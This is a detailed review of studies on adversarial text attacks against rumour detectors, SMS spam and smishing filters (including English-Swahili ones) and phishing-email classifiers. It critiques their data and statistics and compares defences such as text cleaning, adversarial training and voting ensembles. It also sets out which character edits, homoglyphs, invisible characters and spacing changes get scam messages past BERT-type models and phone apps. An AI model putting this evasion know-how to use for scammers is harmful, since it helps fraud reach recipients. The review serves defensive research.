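| Entry | Label changed | Automatic meaning similarity | Meaning kept, according to raters | Both |
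|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadhouse and colleagues | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

TextTrojaners' texts scored higher than those of Roadhouse and colleagues on BLEURT, which measures similarity to the originals, but the raters found that nearly all of TextTrojaners' edits had changed the meaning. Replacing a date or name barely affects the automatic score but can make a true statement false.

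Fact-checking is an extreme case because every detail matters. Nobody rated the rumour threads. Six participants and six organisers did the rating, and the first two raters of each text agreed only moderately. The raters saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, so their ratings measure whether the meaning survived. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the contest did not measure whether an ordinary reader would find the lettering suspicious.

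The automatic score may thus understate how well homoglyphs preserve meaning. It also overstates how well they would get past a well-designed filter, because it doesn't measure how easily software could undo an edit. The BiLSTM uses BERT's tokeniser, so the default cleaning would defeat an attack with invisible characters on either detector. A homoglyph attack can score well because the cleaning code lacks one more rule that would undo it.

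A lookup like the one that helped against VIPER would turn the homoglyphs it recognised back into standard letters but would not change replaced words. It would have to cover a wide range of characters and leave genuine Russian or Greek replies unchanged. Roadhouse and colleagues found their own list of homoglyphs too limited and instead used a public software library, which a defender could also use. Neither the BODEGA paper nor the contest report tests a detector with this protection.

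Ordinary misspellings are harder to reverse. Roadhouse and colleagues note that spell checkers can often detect character edits, but tweets are full of names, slang and hashtags that a spell checker may wrongly change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute the common belief that character attacks are easy to defend against, but the success of their attack, Charmer, against word-recognition defences doesn't show how well a lookup would work against homoglyphs.

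### Replies, spread and outside evidence

BODEGA lets the attack program change any word in a thread, including words in other people's replies. Przybyła and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that an attacker can post replies from anonymous accounts. They cite MALCOM, a 2020 attack that adds a generated comment below a news story to change the detector's decision. But adding a reply is different from rewriting one that somebody else posted.

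The difference matters because replies make up most of a thread. Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, or about 25 words, when these events took place, so the first post is roughly a tenth of an average thread. An attacker who controls only that post would probably succeed less often than the tables suggest. Some replies quote the post and would reproduce its altered letters, but replies typed from scratch would use the normal spelling.

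This protection is missing just after publication. There are no replies yet, so the attacker controls all the text the detector reads. A platform can wait for replies, but the rumour keeps spreading in the meantime.

BODEGA and the contest don't test detectors that use how a rumour spreads. Character edits wouldn't change the input to a detector that used only share times and the links between accounts. A detector that combined text and spread would be partly exposed. For example, it might average a text score of 0.90 and a spread score of 0.80, and label anything above 0.50 a rumour. If misspellings cut the text score to 0.30, the average would fall from 0.85 to 0.55 and the detector would still catch the rumour. If they cut the text score to 0.10, the average would be 0.45 and the detector would miss the rumour.

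An attacker could also try to imitate the spread of ordinary news with a network of accounts, which takes more work than changing letters. Przybyła and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found a detector of fake Twitter accounts vulnerable to manipulated inputs, so a detector that uses evidence other than text isn't necessarily safe from attack.

The fact-checking task gives some idea of how well these attacks work against a detector that compares a claim with outside evidence. SINAI's homoglyphs changed BERT's label on 97% of the fact-checking texts but only 14% of the rumour threads. Fact-checking texts are much shorter, and the detector has to match names and other details in the claim with those in the evidence, so disguising one word can greatly affect the result. However, the program could edit the Wikipedia passages as well as the claim. Przybyła and colleagues note that people do vandalise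 Wikipedia, but if a platform stored its own copy of the evidence, an attacker could edit only the claim.

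## Scam text messages: laboratory models and phone apps

A text-message filter has less information to use than a rumour detector, because its input is one short message, with no replies and no record of how the text has spread. Salman and colleagues attacked three groups of these filters: models they had trained themselves, models published by others on Hugging Face, and phone apps. The messages all came from one collection, so the laboratory models can be compared with working products.

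### The messages and the permitted edits

The collection contains 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024, about 39% of them spam. It combines older research datasets with messages from Twitter and from fraud-reporting services in Australia and the UK. The spam label covers advertising as well as smishing. When the researchers sorted 200 spam messages that the public models had missed, more than half were promotions.

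Only one test covers smishing alone. The BERT model that Salman and colleagues trained caught 910 of 913 messages from Smishtank, a website where people report smishing. They didn't attack those messages.

They describe the attack messages as 300 spam messages drawn at random from their test set, but the published results don't quite fit that description. The percentages for the models correspond to whole numbers of messages out of 392, not 300. Recall on the unedited attack messages should also usually be within about five points of recall on the full test set if the sample is random, but one public RoBERTa model caught 68% of the spam in the test set and 99.7% of the attack messages. The attack messages therefore seem to be unrepresentative, so the change in a detector's recall after an edit is more informative than the recall itself.

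Visible edits had to leave the payload intact and could alter only keywords from a set of 500 common in spam, with at most one changed character per keyword. The researchers inserted a space or a letter, deleted a letter, swapped two letters, or replaced a letter with a similar-looking digit or symbol. A separate attack replaced whole words. It is unclear how many keywords they could change in one message, because the written rule limits only the characters per keyword, but the formula allows only one altered keyword per message.

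The homoglyphs and invisible characters came from code that Boucher and colleagues published. Salman and colleagues don't extend the keyword and payload rules to these edits or report how many edits each message received. A homoglyph in a web address usually breaks the link or sends it elsewhere, so some of the altered messages may no longer have worked as scams.

The researchers apparently prepared the altered messages once and gave the same ones to every detector. This resembles sending a text without first testing it against a detector. A sender who installed the app and kept editing until a message got through would probably do better.

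### Which edits survive delivery

A phone or network could alter unusual characters on the way to the recipient, so Salman and colleagues sent test messages from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone. They used both SMS and RCS, a newer messaging system that runs over the internet, and sent ten messages for each combination of edit type, system and receiving phone. Messages with homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived and displayed correctly on both phones. While the researchers were composing messages, the sending app corrupted characters that reverse the direction of text, so the researchers left these characters out of their realistic attacks.

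The researchers checked the messages by looking at the screen, which can't fully establish whether the altered characters survived transmission. If a network had removed an invisible character or turned a homoglyph back into an ordinary letter, the message would have looked the same. The phone app results are better evidence. The apps caught far fewer messages after these edits, which suggests that the unusual characters reached them. But the paper also reports app results for reversed text, without explaining how the apps received characters that couldn't be sent.

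The test used one SIM card in one country. Other operators may clean messages differently, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge.

### What an unusual character costs the sender

Homoglyphs and invisible characters also make a long SMS more expensive to send. The limits come from 3GPP's *Alphabets and language-specific information* (2022), a specification from the body that writes technical standards for mobile networks. ETSI's *Alphabets and language-specific information* (2024) is the current European edition. A single SMS holds 140 bytes of text, or 1,120 bits. The standard alphabet uses 7 bits per character, and the alternative, UCS-2, uses 16:

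1,120 ÷ 7 = 160 characters

1,120 ÷ 16 = 70 characters

A field in the message specifies which character set the receiving phone should use for the whole text. The standard alphabet has no Cyrillic letters and no zero-width space, so including even one of these characters normally switches the entire message to UCS-2. 3GPP defines extra tables for languages such as Turkish and Hindi, but none for Cyrillic.

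A 150-character cinema reminder fits into one SMS in the standard alphabet. If one letter is Cyrillic, the reminder needs three, because each SMS then holds at most 70 characters. Any sender who pays for each part, including a scammer, would pay three times as much for a message of that length.

Attackers can avoid the extra cost by keeping the message to 70 characters, which still fits into one SMS, or by using RCS, where these limits don't apply. A flat-rate phone contract may also not charge for extra parts. Visible edits with ordinary letters, digits and spaces stay within the standard alphabet, so they cost nothing unless an added character pushes the message into another SMS.

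The switch to UCS-2 might also help an operator spot unusual messages, but it would be a poor reason on its own to block one, because emoji cause the same switch.

### Recall under attack

The attack messages are all spam, so the "accuracy" that Salman and colleagues report for them is recall. The table shows some of their results.

| Detector | Unedited | Inserted letters | Inserted spaces | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
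|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained by the researchers** | | | | | |
| BERT | 99.0% | 96.9% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7% | 76.3% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 75.5% | 49.7% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| SVM | 76.8% | 16.8% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| **Public models** | | | | | |
| DistilBERT | 97.7% | 79.6% | 65.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 86.0% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
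| BERT-tiny | 78.3% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| **Phone apps** | | | | | |
| Mezo | 89.6% | 62.7% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 66.7% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 68.4% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

DistilBERT and BERT-tiny are smaller versions of BERT. The SVM (support vector machine) is an older type of classifier that here uses word counts as input.

Visible edits barely affected the researchers' own BERT. Inserting letters had an attack success rate of only about 2%, compared with 58% for homoglyphs. The model was trained on more than 57,000 messages from the same collection, which probably helped it resist misspellings. Its size doesn't explain the resistance, because it has 28.8 million parameters, about a quarter as many as standard BERT.

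The result looks very different from that of the review experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, in which a single misspelling halved BERT's accuracy. They tried every permitted edit until one worked, whereas the edits to these text messages were prepared in advance. A scam also has a payload that the attacker can't remove and that may help the detector recognise it.

The SVM's results suggest that this evidence may matter. Its text-cleaning code keeps only words made of letters, so it discards phone numbers and much of the information in links. Inserted letters cut its recall from 76.8% to 16.8%, and the recall of two other word-count models with the same cleaning code fell to 12.0% and 8.9%. But these models also read whole words and treat misspellings as unknown, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the misspellings from the effect of discarding phone numbers and link information.

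Homoglyph attacks may look much stronger than visible edits partly because they made more edits. Several models had exactly the same recall with homoglyphs as with invisible characters, which would be expected if both attacks altered nearly every word and left these models little they could recognise. A fair comparison would vary the number of edits, as the East African study *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection (2026)* does.

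The three apps' recall differs by 11 points on unedited messages but by less than three on messages with homoglyphs. Mezo caught the most spam before the attack, but its recall also fell the most, so its high recall on ordinary spam gave it little advantage against disguised messages. Inserted spaces reduced recall more than inserted letters did for all three apps.

Salman and colleagues also tested three online anti-spam services on unedited messages. Two caught only 15% and 31% of the spam, while the third caught 83% but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages. The researchers call every system they tested vulnerable to attack, but they report no attack results for these services.

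### A model that catches more spam after misspelling

Visible edits made one public model, BERT-tiny, better at catching spam. It caught 78.3% of the unedited messages, 87.2% after the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking characters and 89.0% after they inserted letters. If there were 392 messages, the model caught a net 42 more after letters were inserted, too many to attribute to chance.

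Salman and colleagues don't explain the gain. The model may have learnt to treat broken-up words as a sign of spam, because its tokeniser splits misspelt words into fragments, just as it splits the codes, abbreviations and web addresses that often appear in spam. A misspelt keyword could then still make a message look suspicious, even if the model no longer recognises the word. In contrast, one hate-speech detector that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had learnt to associate unknown words with harmless text.

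Researchers could test this explanation by making the same edits to legitimate messages. If the model flagged many of them, it would probably also block a friend's hastily typed message. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so they can't tell whether the model recognised disguised scams or flagged any message with misspellings.

The gain also wouldn't last against an attacker who could see the detector's output, because they could leave a message unedited or use homoglyphs or invisible characters, both of which reduced this model's recall.

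### Invisible characters in BERT and RoBERTa models

The best comparison of BERT and RoBERTa involves two public models from the same developer. Invisible characters reduced recall from 97.7% to 91.3% for the DistilBERT model and from 99.7% to 17.6% for the RoBERTa model. Homoglyphs badly damaged both models' performance.

Differences in text cleaning probably explain most of the gap. DistilBERT normally uses BERT's default cleaning routine, which deletes zero-width characters, while RoBERTa's byte-level tokeniser passes them to the model.

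Cleaning can't be the whole explanation, though. If it had removed every invisible character, the BERT models would have received the original text and their recall wouldn't have changed. But recall fell by four points for the researchers' own BERT and by almost 23 for BERT-tiny. The cleaning may have missed some characters, or the models may have used different settings. There was also only one RoBERTa model, so the size of the gap could be specific to that model.

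Invisible characters lowered the scores of all three phone apps by 33 to 47 points, so the apps probably don't remove all of these characters. The developers could fix this by adding a cleaning rule like BERT's. Salman and colleagues notified the developers of the apps and services six months before publication but received no response.

### Smaller effects in SpamDam

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much smaller effects. They collected 76,577 spam messages, mostly from screenshots posted on Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo, and trained a multilingual version of BERT. They then attacked 250 spam messages in 14 languages, with at most five edits per message. A search program tested different edit positions and kept the most damaging ones.

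Attacks using homoglyphs succeeded 8.4% of the time, those using characters that reverse text 16.8%, and those using deletion characters 20.0%. Attacks using invisible characters never succeeded, which is consistent with multilingual BERT's text-cleaning code.

The limit of five edits may partly explain why this result differs from the 58% success rate of homoglyphs against the other study's BERT. A multilingual model has also seen Cyrillic text in training, so a look-alike letter may confuse it less.

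A less encouraging explanation is that the model labelled most messages spam, including legitimate ones, which would make it hard for any scam to get through. Its training data contained about ten times as many spam messages as legitimate ones. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a balanced set in which ordinary tweets stood in for most legitimate messages, it flagged 70.8% of the legitimate texts. They also trained a model on balanced data, which had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on the same test, but their attack results come from the unbalanced model.

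Only one of the three successful attacks is known to work on a real phone. Reversed text failed the later delivery test, and neither study tested whether deletion characters could be delivered.

SpamDam does separate fraud from advertising. Attacks using deletion characters succeeded on 15% of promotional messages but only 3% of fake account alerts. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that promotions are closest to the boundary between spam and legitimate messages, so a small change is more likely to move them across it. If so, success rates for spam as a whole overstate the danger from disguised smishing. But the 250 messages were divided among ten categories, so each category's rate is based on few messages.

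The attacks worked on English and Spanish messages but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so the writing system alone can't explain the difference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well an older filter detects newer spam. A model trained on messages from 2012 caught 99% of the spam from the same collection but only 71% of spam from early 2022. Nobody had edited the newer messages to deceive the model, so ordinary changes in spam can reduce an outdated filter's recall by almost 30 points.

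The spam model caught only 30% of toxic comments, and about 94% of the comments it flagged were harmless. A toxicity detector caught less than 1% of spam messages. The two tasks evidently depend on different wording, so an attacker can't take a list of words that matter to a toxicity detector and reuse it against a spam filter.

### Training on some edits and facing others

Salman and colleagues retrained their BERT model with altered copies of a tenth of the spam messages, covering every type of edit in the study. The model's recall on messages with homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%.

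According to one section of the paper, the extra training examples came from the training set, but according to another, they came from the test set. If they came from the test set, the model may have trained on some of the messages later used to attack it, in which case the 99.5% would be too optimistic.

In a second experiment, the researchers used only inserted letters and invisible characters for adversarial training. They state that none of the training examples came from the attack messages. The next table compares recall for the three versions of BERT. Some figures in the middle column are calculated from differences the paper reports.

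| Edit | No adversarial training | Trained on two edit types | Trained on all edit types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (among the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (among the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar-looking digits and symbols | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
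| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training carries over almost completely to similar edits but not to homoglyphs, and the final figures support this. After training on two edit types, BERT was within 2.3 points of the fully trained version on every visible edit it hadn't been trained on, but almost 20 points behind on homoglyphs.

The improvement suggests a more hopeful reading for homoglyphs. Training on the two other edit types closed about two-thirds of the gap to the fully trained version, so something useful carried over, although the filter still missed one disguised message in five. For inserted spaces, such training closed only half the gap. BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages with visible edits, so there was little left to gain on those.

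The fully trained BERT caught 97.9% of unedited attack messages and a higher share of those with each type of visible edit. This is suspicious, because an edit shouldn't make a scam easier to recognise. All the altered training examples were spam, so the model could have learned to treat odd characters as a sign of spam. The false-positive rate on ordinary messages rose only from 0.30% to 0.82%, but the test included no legitimate messages altered in the same way. A person who makes many typing mistakes or mixes alphabets might have more messages blocked.

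Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training greatly reduced attack success rates, from 8.4% to zero for homoglyphs and from 20.0% to 4.8% for deletion characters. They trained and tested on the same types of edit, so their experiment doesn't show how well the model would handle new types.

Neither study tests a lookup that turns homoglyphs back into ordinary letters.

### Letting any detector block a message

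A filter can also combine several detectors. Salman and colleagues compared three voting rules, which mark a message as spam if any detector flags it, if more than half do, or if all do. The first rule raises recall because an attacker has to fool every detector with the same message.

Their own BERT, fastText and LSTM models missed 58.7%, 66.6% and 27.6% of messages with homoglyphs. If the three models made their mistakes independently, the recall of the any-vote rule would be:

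1 − (0.587 × 0.666 × 0.276) = 0.892, or 89.2%

The actual figure was 83.4%, so the models tended to miss some of the same messages. Combining them still more than doubled BERT's recall of 41.3%. The LSTM contributed most, since it caught 72.4% on its own.

Replacing the ordinary BERT with the version trained on two edit types raised recall on homoglyphs to 88.6%, according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 91.42%. The same three models caught only 48.6% under majority voting and 20.6% when all three had to agree.

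When the three models are combined, a mistake by any one of them can block a legitimate message. The combination's false-positive rate was 2.94%, compared with 0.82% for the fully trained BERT alone. The single BERT also caught more messages with homoglyphs, 99.5% compared with 88.6% for the combination. The combination is therefore mainly useful against edits that nobody anticipated in training. The researchers didn't design new attacks against it, so even this advantage might shrink against an attacker who could test messages on all three models.

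Larger groups did little better. Using all seven of the researchers' own models, in the versions without adversarial training, raised recall on homoglyphs from 83.4% to 85.0%, while the reported false-positive rate rose from 2.86% to 11.36%. The 11.36% figure can't be right if the individual results are correct. A group can make a false alarm only when at least one member does, so its false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the members' rates, which is 6.4%.

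The figures for the seven public models are consistent, and they show that the group's false-positive rate depends on which models it includes. The group's rate was 13.9%, but one model alone had a rate of 13.0%, and the other six together could have produced at most 2.5%. Removing the worst model would have prevented most of the false alarms, though it might also have lowered recall.

### Precision when spam is rare

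False alarms matter more when most messages are legitimate, because precision depends on π, the proportion of spam among all messages:

precision = (recall × π) ÷ (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The fully trained BERT caught 98.66% of spam in the test set and flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. At those rates, if 5% of 10,000 messages were spam, it would catch about 493 of the 500 spam messages and wrongly flag about 78 of the 9,500 legitimate ones. Precision would be about 86%, so about one flagged message in seven would be legitimate. In the researchers' balanced test set, the same error rates give a precision of 99.2%.

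The next table applies the formula to other filters, using their results on unedited messages.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained BERT | 98.7% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Three models, including BERT trained on two edit types, any vote | 99.5% | 2.94% | 64% |
| Mezo | 92.0% | 4.09% | 54% |
| Seven public models, any vote | 98.2% | 13.90% | 27% |

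An attack lowers precision further, even if it changes only the spam. If all the spam contained homoglyphs and Mezo's recall fell to 41.2%, Mezo would catch 206 of the 500 spam messages but still wrongly flag about 389 legitimate ones, so its precision would fall from 54% to 35%.

The proportion of spam varies. Salman and colleagues cite an older collection in which 13.4% of messages were spam and a recent estimate of 35% for SMS worldwide, so 5% is a demanding test. But if a phone owner receives little spam, many of the blocked messages could be false alarms.

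For bank alerts and login codes, the researchers recommend majority or unanimous voting, because blocking a login code can lock someone out of an account. But they report no false-positive rates for those rules, and the rules missed more than half of the messages with homoglyphs. Missing a scam in this category can also be harmful, because smishing messages often imitate bank alerts. Based on the published figures, the fully trained BERT is the better choice against the edits it was trained to recognise.

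## Smishing in English and Swahili

Smishing takes a different form in East Africa because of mobile-money fraud. Mambina, Ndibwile and Michael (2022) explain in *Classifying Swahili Smishing Attacks for Mobile Money Users* that scammers try to make someone send electronic cash to the wrong account. The payload can therefore be a phone number instead of a link. Many people in the region also mix English and Swahili, so a scammer can replace a suspicious word with its translation without making the message look odd.

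In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, published in August 2026, Denzel Chiuseni and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University Africa compared this language switching with changes to letters and spaces. They gave the edited messages directly to five models, whereas Salman and colleagues sent theirs over a phone network.

### A corpus with few scams

The researchers merged 1,508 Swahili messages from Tanzania with an English-Swahili collection of 62,647. Removing duplicates left 27,037 messages, of which 356 (1.3%) were malicious. They kept a fifth of the corpus for testing, including about 71 malicious messages.

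Dioniz's *A Swahili SMS Scam Dataset and a Machine Learning Tool* appears to describe the smaller collection. A simple model that counts words reached 98.7% accuracy on that collection, so vocabulary alone separates its scams well from ordinary messages. Chiuseni and colleagues don't report how many of the 356 scams came from each collection or were in each language. If most came from one source, the models may have partly learned to recognise that source.

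Random Forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. Their input is TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few messages. The CNN+BiLSTM also takes whole words as input but uses their order. The other two models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are transformers, the same type of neural network as BERT. Both take word pieces as input and were first trained on text in about a hundred languages.

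### From F1 to the Robustness Degradation Ratio

A filter that never flagged anything would be 98.7% accurate on this corpus, so the study uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This equals 2T ÷ (2T + A + M), where T is the number of scams caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of scams missed. The Robustness Degradation Ratio, or RDR, is the share of F1 that an attack removes:

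RDR = (clean F1 − F1 under attack) ÷ clean F1

For example, the strongest character edits lowered mBERT's F1 from 0.9429 to 0.8000, an RDR of (0.9429 − 0.8000) ÷ 0.9429, or 0.152. An RDR of 0 means no loss in F1, and 1 means F1 fell to zero.

Recall can fall sharply even when the RDR is modest. The test set contains 71 scams, and mBERT's clean F1 is possible only if it caught 66, missed five and raised three false alarms. If the false alarms stayed at three, an F1 of 0.8000 after the edits means mBERT caught about 49 scams. Recall would have fallen from 93% to 69%, an attack success rate of about 25%.

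### Results at high strength

Each attack had a low, medium and high setting. Character obfuscation could use homoglyphs, invisible characters or misspellings. The spacing attack added or removed spaces and altered punctuation. Language switching replaced key phrases with their English or Swahili translations, such as "filamu" for "film". The table gives the RDR at the high setting.

| Model | Clean F1 | Characters | Spacing | Language switching |
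|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.894 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 0.988 | 0.915 | 0.249 |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.897 | 0.487 | 0.722 | 0.268 |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 0.152 | 0.322 | 0.027 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 0.233 | 0.351 | 0.048 |

Character edits almost completely disabled the two tree models. An altered word no longer matches their vocabulary, so its TF-IDF value drops to zero. Once enough of the words that indicate smishing are altered, little distinguishes the message from legitimate ones, which made up 98.7% of the training messages.

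The CNN+BiLSTM also loses each altered word, but Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that it can still use the order and context of the unaltered words. This would explain why the medium character attack lowered its score by only 0.025, compared with 0.540 for Random Forest and 0.462 for XGBoost.

The transformers can still use the fragments of an altered word, and their multilingual training may reduce the effect of homoglyphs. If mBERT used BERT's default cleaning code, that code would also have removed the invisible characters.

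But word pieces give only limited protection. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites an evaluation of BERT, RoBERTa and two other language models in which every kind of misspelling noticeably lowered performance on every task.

### Spaces did more damage than altered letters

The spacing attack hurt both transformers more than character edits did, at the medium and high settings. If false alarms again stayed at their clean level, mBERT caught about 35 of the 71 scams after the strongest spacing changes, compared with 49 after the strongest character edits. XLM-RoBERTa caught about 32 after the spacing changes and 42 after the character edits. The spacing changes would thus have let through nearly half the scams that mBERT had caught before the attack, and slightly more than half of those XLM-RoBERTa had caught.

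Text cleaning may explain part of the difference. It can delete an invisible character, but it has to keep ordinary spaces because they separate words. The researchers normalised spacing before training, which can reduce a double space to a single one but can't restore "fi lm" to "film". The attack could also run words together, which changes how the tokeniser splits several words at once.

Salman and colleagues found the same order among visible edits for their BERT model and all three phone apps, so spacing deserves separate tests.

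### Switching language

Language switching hardly affected the transformers, even at the high setting. Chiuseni and colleagues attribute this to multilingual training, which gives a word and its translation similar internal representations. TF-IDF treats the two as unrelated, so translating a telling word removes the evidence it provided. Random Forest lost 70% of its F1 this way. XGBoost used the same kind of input but lost only 25%, so the input alone doesn't determine the loss.

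A more determined attacker could probably do better. The idea for this attack came from *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021), which tested multilingual models on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing random phrases with translations lowered the smaller XLM-RoBERTa model's accuracy from 74% to 65%. When a program searched for the most damaging mixture of the dataset's languages, accuracy fell to 3.5%. Even a search limited to mixing Swahili into English lowered it to 38.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

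Those models had been trained on the task in English only. Models also trained on translated examples were 50.5% accurate against the English-Swahili attack, and training on mixed-language sentences raised accuracy to 58.6%. The smishing task was easier because the training data contained both languages, nobody searched for the translations most likely to cause errors, and the task didn't involve comparing two sentences. Tan and Joty found that their models relied on words shared by both sentences, and translating a word in only one of them breaks that match.

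Ordinary language mixing also lowers the performance of other systems. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), mixing Spanish and English lowered a multilingual search model's score by about 5 points, half the drop for an English-centred model. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports considerable losses for all but one of the moderation models it compared on a set of mixed-language prompts. The near-zero effect on smishing therefore shouldn't be generalised beyond simple translation between two languages the filter was trained on.

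### Editing the words that receive most attention

In preliminary tests, edits placed without regard to the model barely affected either transformer, with an RDR below 0.03 at every strength. Chiuseni and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack on the transformers, using white-box access to choose which parts of a message to alter.

A transformer computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each token when it processes the others. Its final layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The attack averages a token's weight over all H heads:

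ā(t) = (1 ÷ H) × Σ Attentionₕ(t)

It then alters the 3, 6 or 10 tokens with the highest averages. Tokens can be pieces of words, so ten tokens may belong to fewer than ten words. The resulting RDRs were:

| Model and attack | 3 tokens | 6 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, characters | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, characters | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.233 |
| mBERT, spacing | 0.050 | 0.186 | 0.322 |
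| XLM-RoBERTa, spacing | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.351 |
| mBERT, language switching | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language switching | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

At ten tokens, targeted changes to characters and spacing reduced performance by at least five times the upper limit for generic edits. At three tokens, XLM-RoBERTa's performance fell no further than it might have under generic edits.

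The experiment doesn't show that attention identifies the words that matter, because it didn't test the same kinds of edit on ten randomly chosen tokens. Ten edits could affect a third or more of the words in a single SMS, so even random choices would hit some important ones. The researchers acknowledge that a high attention weight doesn't prove a word influenced the decision, and they plan to add a random baseline.

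The generic result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Generic edits at the high setting made Random Forest and XGBoost ineffective, so they must have altered most of the words that identify a scam in most of the messages. It would be surprising if such extensive edits lowered the transformers' performance by under 3% when ten targeted edits lowered it by up to 35%. The preliminary edits may have been lighter than those used on the tree models. The paper includes no table for them and no count of altered words, so the size of the targeting effect is uncertain.

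### How far the conclusions hold

Chiuseni and colleagues conclude that a model's design determines how badly it fails. Their statistical test compares the nine high-strength RDRs of the three older models with the six of the transformers. The older models had the higher RDR in 50 of the 54 pairs (p = 0.0024). But the test treats results from the same models and messages as independent. It also can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the attack, because the two groups faced different attacks.

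The ranking of the models is more reliable than the test, because targeting should have put the transformers at a disadvantage, yet they still lost far less than the tree models to changes in characters and spacing. Salman and colleagues found a similar gap between word-count models and BERT when all received the same messages with inserted letters, although BERT still missed more than half of the messages with homoglyphs.

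Google's language model Gemini wrote the edited messages, which adds another uncertainty. The prompts set the number of substitutions and required phone numbers and names to stay intact, to protect the payload. The researchers checked a sample for readability but don't report its size or how often Gemini followed the instructions. A language model asked to misspell a word may also rephrase the sentence or make too few changes. The exact number of substitutions that the older models faced at the "high" setting is therefore unknown, and the sharp rise in their losses between settings doesn't establish the threshold that the paper claims.

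Some published scores also don't fit the description of the test set. A filter that catches one scam out of 71 and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 2 ÷ 72, or 0.028. XGBoost's F1 after the strongest character edits was 0.011, which missed scams alone can't produce. With one scam caught, that score would require about 110 false alarms, which might have happened if the researchers edited legitimate messages as well. Averaging several runs could also produce it. Either possibility makes the recall estimates above approximate.

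There are so few scams that each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points of recall. At a recall of 69%, chance alone could shift the result by about ten points in either direction, so small differences mean little. The collapse of the tree models is much too large to be due to chance, but the comparison between the two transformers is more doubtful.

According to the paper, XLM-RoBERTa performed better than mBERT on clean text but was more fragile, so clean performance doesn't predict robustness. XLM-RoBERTa's clean F1 corresponds to 66 scams caught and one false alarm, so its lead over mBERT amounts to two fewer false alarms among more than 5,000 legitimate messages. Its performance fell more than mBERT's at high attack strength, but less in five of the six comparisons at low and medium strength.

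The researchers suspect that XLM-RoBERTa concentrates its attention on fewer words, but they don't report measuring this. Text cleaning may also explain the results for character edits. Under the default cleaning rules, a zero-width space would split a word for XLM-RoBERTa, which uses SentencePiece, but not for mBERT.

Random Forest and mBERT provide better evidence that scores on clean text can mislead about robustness to character edits. Their clean F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.941 and 0.943, but character edits reduced one by 95% and the other by 15%.

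Chiuseni and colleagues propose defences but don't test them. They recommend Unicode normalisation to turn homoglyphs back into ordinary letters, but it can't convert Cyrillic look-alikes, which need a separate lookup. Neither method would repair a word split by an ordinary space.

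## Phishing emails

Misspelling a few words in the body of an email changes only its wording, and a detector can examine much more than that. The headers show the sender and the servers that relayed the message. Two common checks, SPF and DKIM, test whether an email comes from the domain it claims. SPF compares the sending server with a list that the domain's owner publishes, and DKIM verifies a cryptographic signature. A detector can also check where links lead, scan attachments and inspect the HTML that controls the layout.

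A scammer who registers a new domain can pass both sender checks, and blacklists take time to add it. *Every Character Counts* (Chiper and Ionescu, 2025) cites a study in which blacklists of senders and links recognised at most 23% of phishing attacks at the outset.

Experiments with character edits use little of this extra evidence. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) replaced links, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and left header data for future work. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, 2024) deleted links, numbers and punctuation. Chiper and Ionescu kept links and HTML tags as part of the text, but their detectors didn't check the sender or follow the links. The success rates below therefore apply only to text analysis, and a complete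 mail filter might still stop some of the emails that evaded these detectors.

### Changing one character in ten

Chiper and Ionescu wanted a detector small enough to run in a browser extension on an ordinary laptop. They trained three networks, CharCNN, CharBiLSTM and the similarly designed CharGRU, to classify an email from its first 1,500 characters. Their dataset contains 227,973 emails from eleven sources, 108,032 of them labelled phishing.

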